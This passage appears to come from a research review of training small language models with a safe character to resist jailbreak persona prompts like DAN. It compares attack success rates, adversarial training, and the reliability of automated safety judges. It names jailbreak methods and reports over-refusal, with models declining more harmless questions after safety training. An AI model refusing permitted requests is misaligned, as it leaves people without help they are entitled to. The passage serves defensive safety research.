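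The share of refusals in the training data also made a large difference. Removing the everyday scenes, which raised that share, cut Qwen2.5-3B's average attack success rate over five tests from 14.41% to 4.58%. Ordinary training showed the same pattern, with a rate of 3.59% when the data included fewer conversations and 14.05% when it included more. On this model, the proportion of refusals mattered much more than whether they came from a character. However, the safe-role model fully answered only 20.0% of the harmless XSTest questions without the scenes, compared with 35.6% with them.

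### Other attempts to train a character

A developer could also describe the safe character in the system prompt instead of training it in. On LRC-4B, this lowered the average attack success rate from 37.19% to 33.03%, while training lowered it to 18.83%. Prompting can still work against a jailbreak persona. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played "ChadGPT", a character free of all restrictions, but refused to when given a "Safety Monitor" prompt.

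In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that training makes a character hard to dislodge. They trained three small chat models to take on each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. They then added instructions to drop any role play and answer as the model's real self, and had a classifier guess the character from the reply. Trained characters held up best on average, while those set by a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant.

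This is less encouraging for defending against persona prompts than it sounds. After training, the new character is arguably the model's real self, so the instruction does little to push it out of character, whereas a DAN prompt tells the model to play someone else. Maiya and colleagues also measured the manner of the replies, not whether the model refused.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on data that contained no refusals. The model was trained to disagree with 66 statements, such as "I insult people", while an adversary altered its internal activations to push it towards agreeing. The success rates of plain harmful requests and five automated jailbreak methods fell to nearly zero. The model also refused 66% of a set of harmless but alarming questions, up from 53%.

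This training contained no harmful requests, so the result supports a link between a model's personality and its refusals. But training the model towards the opposite personality, or on shuffled answers, also eventually reduced harmful replies, though it severely damaged the model's general ability. Some of the protection may therefore come from the adversarial training itself. None of the five methods, which included AutoDAN, was a fixed persona prompt like DAN.

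Training a character can also affect topics outside the training data. On 520 harmful requests that did not overlap with its training questions, Llama complied with 5.19% after ordinary training and 0.58% after safe-role training. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behavior spreads in a similar way. Models trained to give unsafe medical advice also gave unsafe do-it-yourself advice, and the rate in one area predicted the rate in the other. They did not train a safe character or test whether a prompt could displace a trained character.

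### Small models and an automatic judge

All six of Pang and colleagues' models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and large commercial models get far more safety training. So the safe role's weak results on the two chat models are a better guide to what it would add to a finished product than its success on Llama's base version. A company that trains its own model from the base stage could still introduce the character earlier in training.

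Models trained in the same way can also fail on different attacks, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows. Chance variation between questions is unlikely to explain Llama's improvement, because Pang and colleagues used 1,170 prompts. But those prompts reuse at most 55 templates, so a few templates that happened to work on one trained model and not the other could change the average a lot.

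The verdicts come from MD-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) reports F1 scores of 64.7 to 90.4 out of 100 for a version of it on five sets of text replies. F1 combines missed harmful replies and false alarms into one number. Jailbroken replies are especially hard to classify. The evaluators chosen for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* passed 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

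Judges can err in either direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four other judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often overstated how well attacks worked. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found the opposite with general-purpose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which tended to label harmful answers as evasive when they were framed as fiction. A stronger judge counted 26 such answers as compliance, but two of the small models counted none of them.

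An error that affected both of Pang and colleagues' trained models equally would change the rates but probably not their order. An error that depended on style could change the order, because the safe-role model refuses with reasons and moral reflection while the ordinary one uses stock phrases. Human labels for a sample of replies from both versions of Llama would show whether the 16-point difference remains.
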